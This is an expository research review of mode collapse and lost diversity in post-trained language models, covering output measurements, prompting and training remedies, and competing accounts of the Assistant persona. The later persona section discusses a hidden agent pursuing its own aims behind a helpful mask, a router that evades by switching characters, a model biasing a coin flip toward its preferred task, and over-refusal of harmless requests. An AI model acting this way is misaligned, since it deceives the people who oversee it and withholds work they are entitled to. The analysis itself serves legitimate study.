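C is the chance that two answers match, and the KL distance averages over people's answers. If training brings this distance down to 0.01, C for the model and C for people can differ by at most 0.1. SFT reduces this distance, so with enough data and a flexible enough network it must also bring the model's variety close to people's.

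Small datasets can instead reduce variety. The one model that started close to the human level became less varied at first, and its ratio on an American survey reached 2.2 before it recovered. Random error in the fit helps explain why. Suppose people split evenly on a question, so two people's answers match half the time. One small sample might lead a model to a 70/30 split, and another might lead a model to 30/70. The two models average to an even split, but two answers from either model match 58% of the time.

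These results count against the idea that SFT inherently narrows a model. But they come from multiple-choice answers and short programs, where researchers could collect thousands of human responses to the same kinds of question. A developer rarely has many good answers to one request for a story, and has even less reason to collect them if another model can write the examples cheaply.

### One kind of adviser

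Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence about character in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*. They sorted replies to 1,280 requests for advice on Reddit into five types. One type reassures and supports the person, another challenges them constructively, and a third gives neutral practical help. The other two are failures, one comforting people in ways that bypass their judgement and the other harsh without offering a way forward.

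Among well-rated human replies, 46.2% were of the supportive type, compared with between 91.3% and 99.8% of replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The effective number of types was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models. With a different judge model, the size of this gap changed, but the models' replies were still less varied than people's.

This narrowness differs from telling one joke five times, because each reply dealt with a new situation. The models could have adapted their approach each time, but they mostly didn't. A fixed, reassuring character would explain that well. But the human replies came from many people, and one kind person answering all 1,280 posts might also reassure nearly everyone. The comparison shows that each model behaves like one adviser rather than a crowd, which is roughly what its developer intended.

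The change again came mainly with SFT. In Olmo 3, the supportive share rose from 26.9% in the base model to 70.2% after SFT and 78.2% after DPO, then fell to 74.0% in the final Instruct model. The SFT examples therefore established the supportive manner, which DPO and reinforcement learning then adjusted.

Training Instruct on the human replies raised the effective number of types from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, about the human level, but made the advice worse. The retrained models copied the range of human approaches without the skill that makes a challenge useful. Where the human reply had been a constructive challenge, 57% to 68% of their replies were merely harsh. In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked the retrained models above Instruct only about a quarter of the time, even when judging which reply would help more in the long run.

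Kumar and colleagues got better results by having the model write the advice itself, using a human reply to guide its approach, and then training it with rewards for quality. Raters expected this version to help people more in the long run than Instruct, though they also saw more potential for harm. Training data can therefore broaden a model's manner without making its advice worse, provided the model does not also have to copy the wording.

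### The same answers from different companies

Models from different developers give similar answers to open-ended questions, which suggests that narrow answers don't come only from one developer's choices. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers per question from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same question was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

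Some of the overlap was word for word. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and shared several other phrases. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if the models never overlapped.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the similarity between answers to unrelated questions, which is about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between answers that responded to the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and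 time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average similarities between different models.

Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all of Jiang and colleagues' same-question pairs under a sampling method meant to increase variety. The same-question share is still two to three times as large, so a real effect remains after the correction. The figure of eight models is also less striking than it sounds, because the top 50 would come from about 22 of the 25 models if the answers were so alike that a model's identity made no difference.

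In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fell into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 such metaphors from 15 models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and had a language model label the comparisons. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weaving in 13.6%. In answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open models, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. The answers still lack variety, but they have one dominant metaphor and many rare alternatives rather than two main groups. Time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so answers on most other subjects would be more varied.

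People might favour the river too, since the comparison goes back to Heraclitus. Neither team measured how often they do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compares models with human writers. All its prompts allow many answers, and 100 of the prompts were written or chosen by hand. One of those 100, according to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), asks the model to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. A classifier trained on 1,100 human-labelled pairs puts answers that are effectively the same into one group, and the score is the number of groups. The 20 models tested gave significantly less varied answers than the human writers. The classifier agrees with human labels only about 79% of the time, as Khoriaty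 and colleagues point out, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

In the same test, larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family, so the results for 7-billion-parameter models could understate the problem in larger ones. Models in a family usually share much of their training data and their intended character, so neither obviously explains the difference. A larger model may learn its training examples more exactly, including their narrowness.

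### Shared data, a shared character or a shared objective

A shared objective cannot by itself make different companies' models agree, because the starting model and the rewards determine which answers reward training strengthens. Suppose two base models each compare time to a river 40% of the time and to each of four other things, including a thief, 15% of the time. If each model answers once, both choose the river 16% of the time. If typicality bias then cubes and rescales the probabilities, the river's share rises to about 83% in each model, and both choose it about 68% of the time. If the second model had started with the thief as its favourite instead, the same training would have made the two models give the same answer less often.

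The models must therefore have something else in common, most likely their data. All large base models learn from much the same web text, in which rivers are a common metaphor for time. West and Potts's random-number test fits this explanation because post-training amplified a preference the base model already had. Raters with similar tastes would also push different companies' models in the same direction.

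Reward models could also reduce variety by ranking answers that people consider equally good. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each answer or pair of answers. Reward models' scores matched people's less well when the answers were of similar quality. Some drop is inevitable, since small differences are harder to rank than large ones, but training on these scores still amplifies their errors.

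Word-for-word overlap points more specifically to post-training data. A shared character might lead two models to write cheerful advertisements, but it would not obviously lead both to write "Elevate your iPhone with our". Training on examples written by other chat models would explain the shared phrase, and so would training on chatbot text from the web. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with synthetic text as possible causes, but tested neither. The phrase could also be common in human advertising, which would make older web text the source.

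A shared character is a better explanation for the advice, where models from three companies took the same reassuring approach to very different problems. But the companies may have arrived at that character through similar data, because each trains on examples of a patient and supportive assistant. To separate the effects of character and data, researchers could train two copies of one base model on SFT examples, using a different teacher for each copy. The teachers would have the same manner but different favourite phrases and metaphors. If the copies shared that manner but used different metaphors for time, the metaphors would have come from the teachers' text. If both copies still described time as a river, the metaphor would more likely have come from the base model.

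## Whether the variety is lost or only hidden

A chat model that answers "California" whenever someone asks it to name a US state can still list the other 49. Its default answer has narrowed, but the alternatives remain in the network, and the model gives them when asked differently. Post-training could also do deeper damage, so that a model keeps giving its usual answer even when the user asks for another, or fails to recognise which answer would fit the request. Most of the measurements so far can't distinguish these cases, because they come from repeating one plain request and comparing the answers.

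A better prompt should bring the variety back if it is only hidden, but restoring lost variety requires retraining the model.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling, a prompting method from Zhang and colleagues, has the user ask for several answers with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee instead of one, without changing the network.

They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts of each kind and 30 answers per prompt. The table gives the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, as a percentage, averaged over several models.

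| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers in a list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling increased variety by a factor of 1.6 for stories, 1.9 for poems and 2.1 for jokes. The larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as the smaller ones. In one example, the model continued a story from the words "Without a goodbye". All three stories from the ordinary prompt begin with a woman called Elara who has vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story is about a friend's email announcing a move to Patagonia, another is about the last star going out, and a third is about a DJ who collapses at his turntables.

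The probabilities contribute less than the method's name suggests. Going by the table, a plain list achieves about 60% of the gain for stories, two thirds for poems and nearly 90% for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. On simple questions with up to 50 answers, GPT-4o's coverage score was 90% with the plain request and 84% when it was also asked for probabilities, although a small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities.

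Human ratings give more support to asking for probabilities. On a four-point scale of variety, people rated pairs of stories 2.74 when the stories were requested singly, 2.76 when they came from plain lists, and 3.06 when they came from verbalized sampling. Asking for probabilities may therefore help more with long texts than with short answers.

Zhang and colleagues also asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each. The probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text (KL divergence 0.12). When they asked for one state at a time, the model mostly repeated a few, such as California and Texas.

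This test shows that the model can describe a wide distribution, but not that it can produce one. The 0.12 figure comes from the probabilities the model wrote down, not from how often it named each state. The target also reflects which states people write about, so a user who wanted a fair draw from all 50 would need a different target.

### Why a list escapes the collapsed answer

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to different prompts collapsing to different modes. Typicality bias favours the most typical reply as a whole. For a single joke, that is the best-known one, but for a list of five it is the most typical list, which usually has five different jokes because people rarely repeat a joke in a list.

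Suppose a base model writes 99 lists of different jokes for every list that contains a repeat. If training cubes these odds, as in the earlier example with γ at 3, they become almost a million to one. The same training that makes the model tend to give the same joke whenever it is asked for one would therefore make its lists more reliably varied.

The lists can still collapse. If a model returns the same five jokes every time, six of its lists contain 30 jokes, which form 435 pairs, and only 75 of those pairs match a joke with its own copy. The model would score well on average distance between pairs even though it produced only five different jokes. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a list has recovered the base model's full range.

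Verbalized sampling, which asks for a list of answers, can bring back variety in the answers without changing the character who gives them. The jokes that Zhang and colleagues print as an example include a "latte love", a sad coffee called "Depresso" and a cold brew on a gap year. The five jokes are different, but all are gentle, and the same mild-mannered Assistant could have told them.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

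A model can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to follow it when it answers once per request. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect the answer. With a target split evenly between 1 and 5, it always answered 1.

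Jang and colleagues measured the error by total variation distance, the share of the probability that would have to move for two distributions to match. If the target is 70% A, always choosing A gives an error of 0.3. On five such tasks, they tried eight ways of asking for one answer at a time, including some with examples or step-by-step reasoning, and the average errors ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. When they asked for the distribution itself, as probabilities or as a list of examples, the error was about 0.03.

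That contrast shows little about what the model knows, because the prompt had already given the target and the model only had to repeat it. A second experiment is a better test, since the model had to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had an average error of 0.46 against the real ones. Asking for the distribution of answers in a single request reduced the error to 0.22, which is much better but still far from accurate.

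In a smaller test with 50 calls for each combination of person and question, 57% of the combinations produced the same answer every time. A description with only six attributes fits many people, who don't all agree, so the answers should vary even though a single real person would repeat an opinion.

Post-training makes the gap larger. Across small Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the base versions had average errors of about 0.2 on a similar set of tasks, and the chat versions had errors between 0.34 and 0.54. In OLMo 2, the error rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. More training does not by itself cause the problem, since a version of Qwen with much further training on code, but none on instructions, did slightly better than its base model. Post-training worsened a weakness the base models already had, as all of them failed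 to sample well from the two hardest targets.

The word "cannot" in the paper's title applies to answers drawn one at a time from a fixed prompt. A program could sample from the distribution a model describes with an ordinary random-number generator. Jang and colleagues also got more varied answers by changing the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description from call to call. The models could therefore still give the alternative answers, and these surface features of the prompt helped determine which one they gave. The changes reduced GPT-4o's error on the survey questions from 0.46 to 0.36. In a smaller Qwen model, the distance between the pooled answers and the distribution the model itself described also fell, from 0.51 to 0.29.

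Raising the temperature would not have had the same effect, as Janus's tests on text-davinci-002 had suggested. On some of the tasks, GPT-4o's most likely answer was more than e¹⁴ (about 1.2 million) times as likely as the next. Turning such odds into a 70 to 30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

### Losing the other side of an argument

A user who wants something other than the default can ask for it or show the model examples. Steerability is how well the model then adopts the view or manner the user wants. This kind of steering uses only the prompt, unlike steering along the Assistant Axis, which changes the model's activations.

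In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing chat models from three families with their base models on tasks such as predicting a person's next survey answer from that person's earlier ones. The chat models were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill with the same kind of examples, they did better than the base models in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. So the chat models could still use examples, but had trouble when the examples pointed away from what they would otherwise have said. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that post-training gives models strong expectations that a few examples can't override, but they did not test this.

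In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) watched such a loss develop. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural-value dimension, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they used SFT to train one copy of a model towards each end. They did this with GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model, then tested the copies on questions left out of the training.

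Early in the first pass through the training data, the models already chose the trained side by default on nearly all the new questions, including those about areas of life that the training never mentioned. Dierking and colleagues call this default collapse. At first the models still followed an instruction to answer from the opposite side, but they did so less and less as training continued. Training with RLHF and DPO had similar effects, and a weaker KL penalty worsened the loss of steerability.

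A model that ignores such an instruction might be unable to tell which answer fits it, or might be able to identify the answer but not give it. To separate these cases, Dierking and colleagues showed the models both answers and asked which one expressed a given value. The models also failed this test on most of the questions where steering failed, so the researchers class most of the failures as "can't" and only a small share as "won't".

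"Can't" may be too strong. A question counted as recognised only if the model matched the right answer to both values. Guessing separately for each value would succeed a quarter of the time, but the fully trained Llama copies scored close to zero, probably because they picked the trained answer regardless of the question, as they did in the steering test. That looks more like an automatic answer than lost knowledge.

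Dierking and colleagues also trained these Llama copies further on recognition questions alone. After a small number of updates, both recognition and steerability had risen from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and the models largely kept their trained default. This suggests that the variety was hidden rather than lost, since lost knowledge would presumably have taken longer to rebuild. However, they acknowledge that the two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so some of the gain in steerability may simply have carried over from the recognition task.

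The loss also appeared later in free writing than when the models chose between two answers. Some copies that no longer chose the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words, until further training weakened that ability too. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a view look lost even though the model can still express it.

The experiment by Dierking and colleagues shows that one-sided training can collapse a model's default answers well before the model loses the ability to depart from them. They do not present this as a description of deployed models. Developers combine many aims in post-training, and nobody releases a model trained only on multiple-choice questions where the individualist answer is always marked correct.

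### What the training remedies show

If changing one part of training brings variety back, that is evidence about the cause. Diverse preference optimization, from Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps DPO and changes only the pairs it learns from. The preferred answer is the rarest good one, and the rejected answer is the most common poor one. On the task where Llama kept inventing people called Astrid, this made the answers up to 45.6% more varied than ordinary DPO did, with better quality scores. On a task where the model proposed keywords for a story, variety rose by 74.6%. So DPO doesn't have to narrow a model, but it does when nothing in the preference data favours a rare answer over a common one.

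Reinforcement learning can also make a model's output more varied if the reward depends on the model's other outputs. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, trained a small Qwen chat model to follow distributions given in the prompt. Before training, the model could name the distribution but not follow it. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 68%. The best fix that needed no training removed only 19% of the error.

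Their method draws a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one the reward

A = 2(q − p̂)

Here q is the probability the answer should have, and p̂ is the share of the other answers in the group that match it. Suppose heads should come up 30% of the time but makes up 80% of the other answers. Then another heads answer gets a reward of 2 × (0.3 − 0.8) = −1, and a tails answer gets 2 × (0.7 − 0.2) = +1. An ordinary reward scores each answer alone, so it can't penalise a good answer for being repeated many times.

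One to three hours of training on a GPU reduced the probability of heads to 4%. The typical error, after allowing for chance, was still 0.38 on kinds of distribution the model had not been trained on, so it had improved but still did not sample reliably. The result supports GX-Chen and colleagues' view that the target of reinforcement learning matters more than the algorithm.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) offers some of the best evidence that variety can be hidden. The researchers trained 12 chat models to draw numbers from mathematical distributions, using data that contained no cities or days of the week. Yet when asked for a random weekday, one Qwen model's preference for Wednesday fell from about 80% to 40%. The total probability a Gemma model gave to four cities fell from 74% to 15% or 24%, depending on the training method. Training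 on numbers can't have taught the model the names of other cities, so it must have already learned them. The training also made the models worse at grade-school maths.

Mode-conditioned training, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, teaches a single model to give varied answers when the system prompt assigns it different roles, and one ordinary answer when no role is given. The roles are only numbered, as in "You are role 3", with no description. In training, the model answers each request in six roles, and each answer is rewarded for its distance from the nearest other answer, but only if a reward model rates it good enough. On open-ended requests from real users, this raised a Qwen model's average embedding distance between answers from 0.13 to 0.48, compared with 0.27 for diverse preference optimization.

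In the control experiments, numbered roles without the training produced much less variety, and training on quality alone produced even less. Rewarding variety alone produced the most variety, but the model's accuracy collapsed when it used the roles. Even when the trained roles give different answers, those answers can follow a pattern. Asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The six trained roles named six different books, but these included *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

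Stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues propose, is aimed at opinions. The developer decides how often each view should appear across a set of prompts, a judge model classifies the answers, and training penalises departures from that mix. In theory, the best model gives view s a probability of

p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α

where p_RLHF is the view's share under ordinary RLHF, q is the share the developer wants, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target counts. If RLHF alone would give two views 98% and 2%, and the developer wants them equal, an α of 0.5 gives 87.5% and 12.5%. The relative probabilities of answers within each view stay as RLHF would have left them. A model could therefore meet the target perfectly and still make the same argument for each side every time. In two small trials, the method moved the mix of views on one value dimension closer to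 its target while reward training pushed the model towards one side of another. It treats default collapse as a result of what the developer asked for, which a developer can change without giving up reward training.

Two further remedies draw on the base model, so they are weaker evidence about what a chat model still contains. Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned base models on many different answers to each task, from more than 40 sources. The resulting models usually matched the base models' steerability and sometimes exceeded it, which is more evidence that SFT on broad data need not narrow a model. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, took finished chat models and returned one block of layers to its state before post-training. Six layers were enough in a Llama model, while a Qwen model needed 16. Variety rose on creative writing, open questions and maths, with little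 loss of quality, and rose further when they combined the method with changes to the prompt. Much of the narrowing may therefore sit in a limited part of the network. But because the restored layers come from the base model, the result doesn't show whether the chat model had lost the variety or only hidden it.

### Whether prompting can repair the collapse

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning while the model is answering and without further training. Their conclusion rests mainly on making Olmo 3 skip its written reasoning. The model still had to give one answer to the same request, and they did not ask it for a list, as verbalized sampling does. The failure of this one change is no reason to expect every other inference-time change to fail, so their result is compatible with the gains from verbalized sampling.

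Those who say the variety is lost are right in a narrower sense. A prompt that draws out variety doesn't change the probabilities behind the plain request, so the next person who asks for a joke about coffee will still get the one about it being mugged. In Arabi and colleagues' small model, some errors also barely responded to prompting, although the task was to match exact probabilities, which is harder than giving several different answers.

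Zhang and colleagues tested Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model with a public version from each stage of post-training. When they asked for one poem at a time, the variety score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed at around 30% through all the stages, and after DPO it was still 66.8% of the base model's score.

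In this model, DPO hid almost all of the variety it seemed to remove, since a different request brought it back. Prompting recovered only part of the variety lost between the base model and SFT. Some of the missing third may have been bad poetry, and the rest may really be gone. The same test on Olmo 3 would show whether narrow SFT data make the loss permanent. If Think's lists were much less varied than Instruct's straight after SFT, learning from only two teachers would have removed answers that prompting can't bring back.

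## Whether the Assistant accounts for everything the model writes

A fuller or livelier Assistant would help with narrow, hedged answers only if the Assistant produces them, and some other part of the network could be responsible. In its summary *persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that the Assistant persona explains an important part of how current systems behave, but less sure that it explains everything or will explain as much in future. The dispute is mainly about agency, which here means having goals and acting to reach them. There are at least five accounts of where a chat model's agency lies, and they have different implications for the variety of its answers.

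### Five accounts of who is speaking

The best-known account began as a drawing that, according to the RLHF Book, a Twitter user called TetraspaceWest made in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT launched. It shows GPT-3 as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, and GPT-3 after RLHF as the same monster holding up a small smiley-face mask. On this account, the network has aims of its own, possibly quite unlike a person's. It plays the Assistant because doing so serves those aims, and could in principle stop playing it. Since nobody knows what the aims would be, the account predicts little about narrow output. But if the aims caused the narrowness, the same favourite answers should turn up whichever character the model plays.

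The longer version of the persona selection paper, on Anthropic's alignment blog, describes a contrasting view in which the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and the Assistant is a person inside it. The network is neutral about what happens in the simulation, as the laws of physics are about human affairs. In the strict version of this view, a chat model is still purely a predictor of text. A looser version allows small additions, such as a filter that keeps sexual content out of everything the model writes. If this account is right, narrow answers come from a narrow character, so a different character should give different answers. Anything the character doesn't control, such as the roll of a die, should also have the same odds as in the real world.

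Post-training might also create a simple mechanism, or router, that chooses which character speaks. For example, if a developer trained a model to keep users engaged, the model could learn to estimate how bored the user is and switch to a new personality when the estimate gets too high. The system would then act to hold the user's attention even though none of the personalities had that goal. A router that always picked the same character would make the output narrow even if the network could simulate hundreds, while one that switched often would produce clusters of similar answers.

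A router could also produce evasive answers without any character being evasive. In Anthropic's example, a model can voice Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. The developer trains the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie or to switch to Bob, who truthfully says he doesn't know. The user would see the same reply either way. A commenter on the post suggested training a detector on the model's internal activity when a character lies, then checking whether the detector also reacts when the model switches to Bob.

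In the actor account, another humanlike persona plays the Assistant. It might play the part faithfully, adding nothing of its own, or it might use the part to pursue its own goals. Some models do reason as if they were playing a role. When Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked a reasoning model what it really thought about women and men, its reasoning included a plan to respond diplomatically "as ChatGPT". An actor's own habits could carry over into every role, which would fit the finding in *Breaking Homogeneity* that random personas added little variety.

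Finally, the network may be simulating a whole story in which the Assistant is a character, and the story may develop in a way that no character intends. A helpful assistant could turn corrupt because that is what usually happens in such stories. This account fits Janus's attractors well, since a plot tends to lead to its usual ending, but it explains less when the whole answer is a single number.

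### Text outside the conversation

Nearly all post-training data are conversations, so testing a model on text that isn't formatted as a conversation gives some idea of how much of the base model remains. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", without any chat formatting, it continued the text as a Jupyter notebook, a file that mixes code and notes, instead of writing a poem. An odd message can have this effect even inside a chat. When a user's turn contained only a programmer's placeholder for a prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the rest of a Python script.

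The researchers report that text a chat model writes outside conversations usually looks much like a base model's, with no more sign of coherent goals. They take this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth account, because a network with its own goals should have them outside conversations too.

It could also mean that mode collapse is confined to the Assistant's turns, but the researchers report only a general impression and single examples, which can't show how varied the text is. The older text-davinci-002 gave narrow outputs even for greentexts, which looked nothing like instructions. Comparing fifty continuations of the same unformatted opening from a chat model and its base model would help settle this. If the chat model's continuations were much less varied, post-training would have changed the model's predictions in general, not only its representation of the Assistant.

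### A coin that lands the Assistant's way

Anthropic also ran a more controlled experiment, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that says a coin flip will decide between two tasks, one that Claude prefers and one it disprefers. The text stops just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. In the printed example, the model wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, the other result 1% of the time, and something else the rest of the time.

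The full experiment paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and tried each pair both ways round, which made 50 prompts. Claude's bias generally followed the preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near 50%. A model that had simply collapsed on "heads" would have favoured the preferred task in only half of the prompts.

The result counts against the strict operating-system account, because a pure predictor of text should give even odds to a coin that the user is flipping. The looser version can explain it as "persona leakage", in which post-training makes the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes. On the shoggoth account, the network itself has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. On the narrative account, the model has learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. The researchers therefore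 think the experiment rules out only the extreme view that chat models are pure predictors.

Leakage could explain why narrowing spreads to text in which the Assistant doesn't appear. But chat models' stories lose much of their variety even though Danilov and colleagues found almost none of the Assistant's features in story characters. The sameness may come from the Assistant as author rather than from the characters. A feature that makes the model comment on how a story should be written was active at the start of every story the researchers requested. When they suppressed the features for immersive writing, the text read like the Assistant attempting a story.

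### Features found only after post-training

Most of a chat model's internal features already exist in its base model. According to Anthropic's post, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that under 1% of features were specific to the chat model. In this and similar studies, the new features often concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers between conversation turns.

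A small share of the features can still have a large effect, since one refusal feature could determine an entire reply. Evasive answers are common when the model refuses or is asked about emotions, so some evasiveness may come from post-training as well as from cautious people in the base model's training text. The count of new features could also be too low if features carried over from the base model are easier to find and interpret. Anthropic's researchers can't yet tell whether the new features extend the Assistant or do something unrelated to any character.

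### Looking for preferences behind the mask

If one agent is behind all the characters a model plays, its preferences might appear in each of them. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues looked for such preferences in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). They had each model repeatedly choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and scored every task from these choices. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the scores from the model's activations.

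The researchers trained the probe on the Assistant's choices, but it also worked for other characters. An evil persona's scores correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, so a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences should have predicted the persona's scores about that badly. Its predictions instead correlated at +0.24 with the persona's real scores. In Gemma, the characters' average chance of picking a given task rose from about 5% when the researchers used the probe's direction to steer against that task to about 95% when they steered towards it.

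The characters seem to share some of the machinery for representing preferences, even when their preferences are opposite. Gilg and colleagues found no clear set of preferences common to all of them. This is evidence against a shoggoth with strong tastes of its own, although a simple probe could miss aims that rarely affect a choice between everyday tasks. Even without a hidden agent, every character that uses the shared machinery could become less varied if post-training made the model more decisive whenever it compares options.

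*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides more direct support for the persona account. The characters in its stories respond differently to a trigger, and the models picked up the responses of those who most resembled an assistant. In one test, the researchers put the trigger in the user's first message, which combined one of five questions with a sentence forbidding the Assistant to recommend something. The models still responded like the more assistant-like characters, though less often than in longer conversations. The pattern also held for other personas set by a system prompt, and in base models prompted with sample conversations.

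The persona account predicts that chat models should be influenced more by story characters who resemble the Assistant, whereas plain imitation of the stories would not obviously favour those characters. Stories about mild, careful professionals could therefore make chat models milder and more careful, even if the stories never mention AI. This is still a guess, because the experiments tested specific triggered behaviours and not dullness.

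### Mode collapse and conditioned predictors

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and four co-authors, discusses the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. It holds that a model trained with RLHF still predicts text, but as if it had been told more about the text's source, for example that the speaker is a very helpful AI. The paper finds this plausible but uncertain, partly because of mode collapse. A conditioned predictor should keep using several equally good ways of answering, but reward-trained models often find one that scores well and get stuck on it.

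They trace the difference to the mistakes that each kind of training penalises. Suppose people give ten answers to a question equally often. Base training penalises a model for assigning too little probability to what people write. A model that gives only one of the ten answers therefore has an infinite KL distance from people's answers, while one that gives all ten but puts half its probability on nonsense is only 1 bit away. If a rater's approval measures how likely a person would be to write an answer, RLHF uses the KL distance in the other direction. The model that writes nonsense is then infinitely far away, and the one that gives a single answer is about 3.3 bits away. Base training can therefore penalise a model only lightly for writing things nobody would write, and RLHF can do the same for leaving out things that people would.

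The 3.3-bit penalty is still above zero, so perfect training would bring back all ten answers. The argument therefore explains collapse only if training falls short. It also depends on a doubtful assumption, since raters judge how good an answer is, not how often people would write it. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that small differences in reward can make even the result of perfect training extremely narrow. A collapsed model could then still be a conditioned predictor that treats weak evidence as overwhelming. The hypothesis is harder to reconcile with collapse among answers that earn the same reward, as in the runs where a model learned to say only 2.

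Hubinger and his co-authors suggest that mode collapse might make AI safer. They want to use advanced models to predict what trustworthy people would write, for example in research on AI safety. A model that spreads its probability widely would often write things no human would, which could be a serious problem for this plan. They see no need for safety researchers to work on mode collapse, because developers will want to fix it anyway.

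Whether collapse helps depends on what the model collapses to. The same paper points out that rewarding helpfulness may train the model to predict a helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful, because both would earn the reward. A model could collapse to either. The paper's example of collapse is a model that has learned to avoid harm so thoroughly that it refuses harmless requests.

### Would any character roll a loaded die?

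When Janus had a speaker report the roll of a fair die, text-davinci-002 still favoured the highest number. An honest speaker's personality can't explain this, because personality doesn't affect how a die lands. A speaker who cheats or makes up the result could explain it, as could a story in which the dice land as the plot requires. But base models learned from text with the same cheats and stories, and they came closer to an even spread in most of the random-number tests.

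The main reply is that the model simulates its character, but imperfectly. Anthropic's post compares such errors to a character in a novel who claims that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may want the character to be wrong, may not know the right temperature, or may be using the number for another purpose, such as a coded message. Only the third possibility would count against the persona account. A chat model that miscounts the letters in a word is probably like the novelist who doesn't know the temperature.

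This reply is less convincing for dice. The base models' better results suggest that the skill existed before post-training, and text-davinci-002 gave a fairly even spread of random numbers when the prompt looked like a Python session. If defenders answer that post-training damaged the model's ability to portray chance in ordinary prose, they are restating the mode collapse they set out to explain. Some defenders of the simulator idea accept this and treat mode collapse as a separate effect that makes the character's behavior more predictable.

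When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning but began its answer with "No" before correcting itself. Anthropic's researchers suspect that the model is simulating an Assistant who knows the answer but says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions. A simpler explanation is that post-training trained the model to start its answers to such questions with "No", regardless of what came next.

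If any strange answer can be explained as the model playing the Assistant badly, no answer can refute the theory. One way to keep the theory testable would be to accept that explanation only when the model also fails at the same task in other formats and voices. Letter-counting would probably meet that condition, but the loaded die would not.

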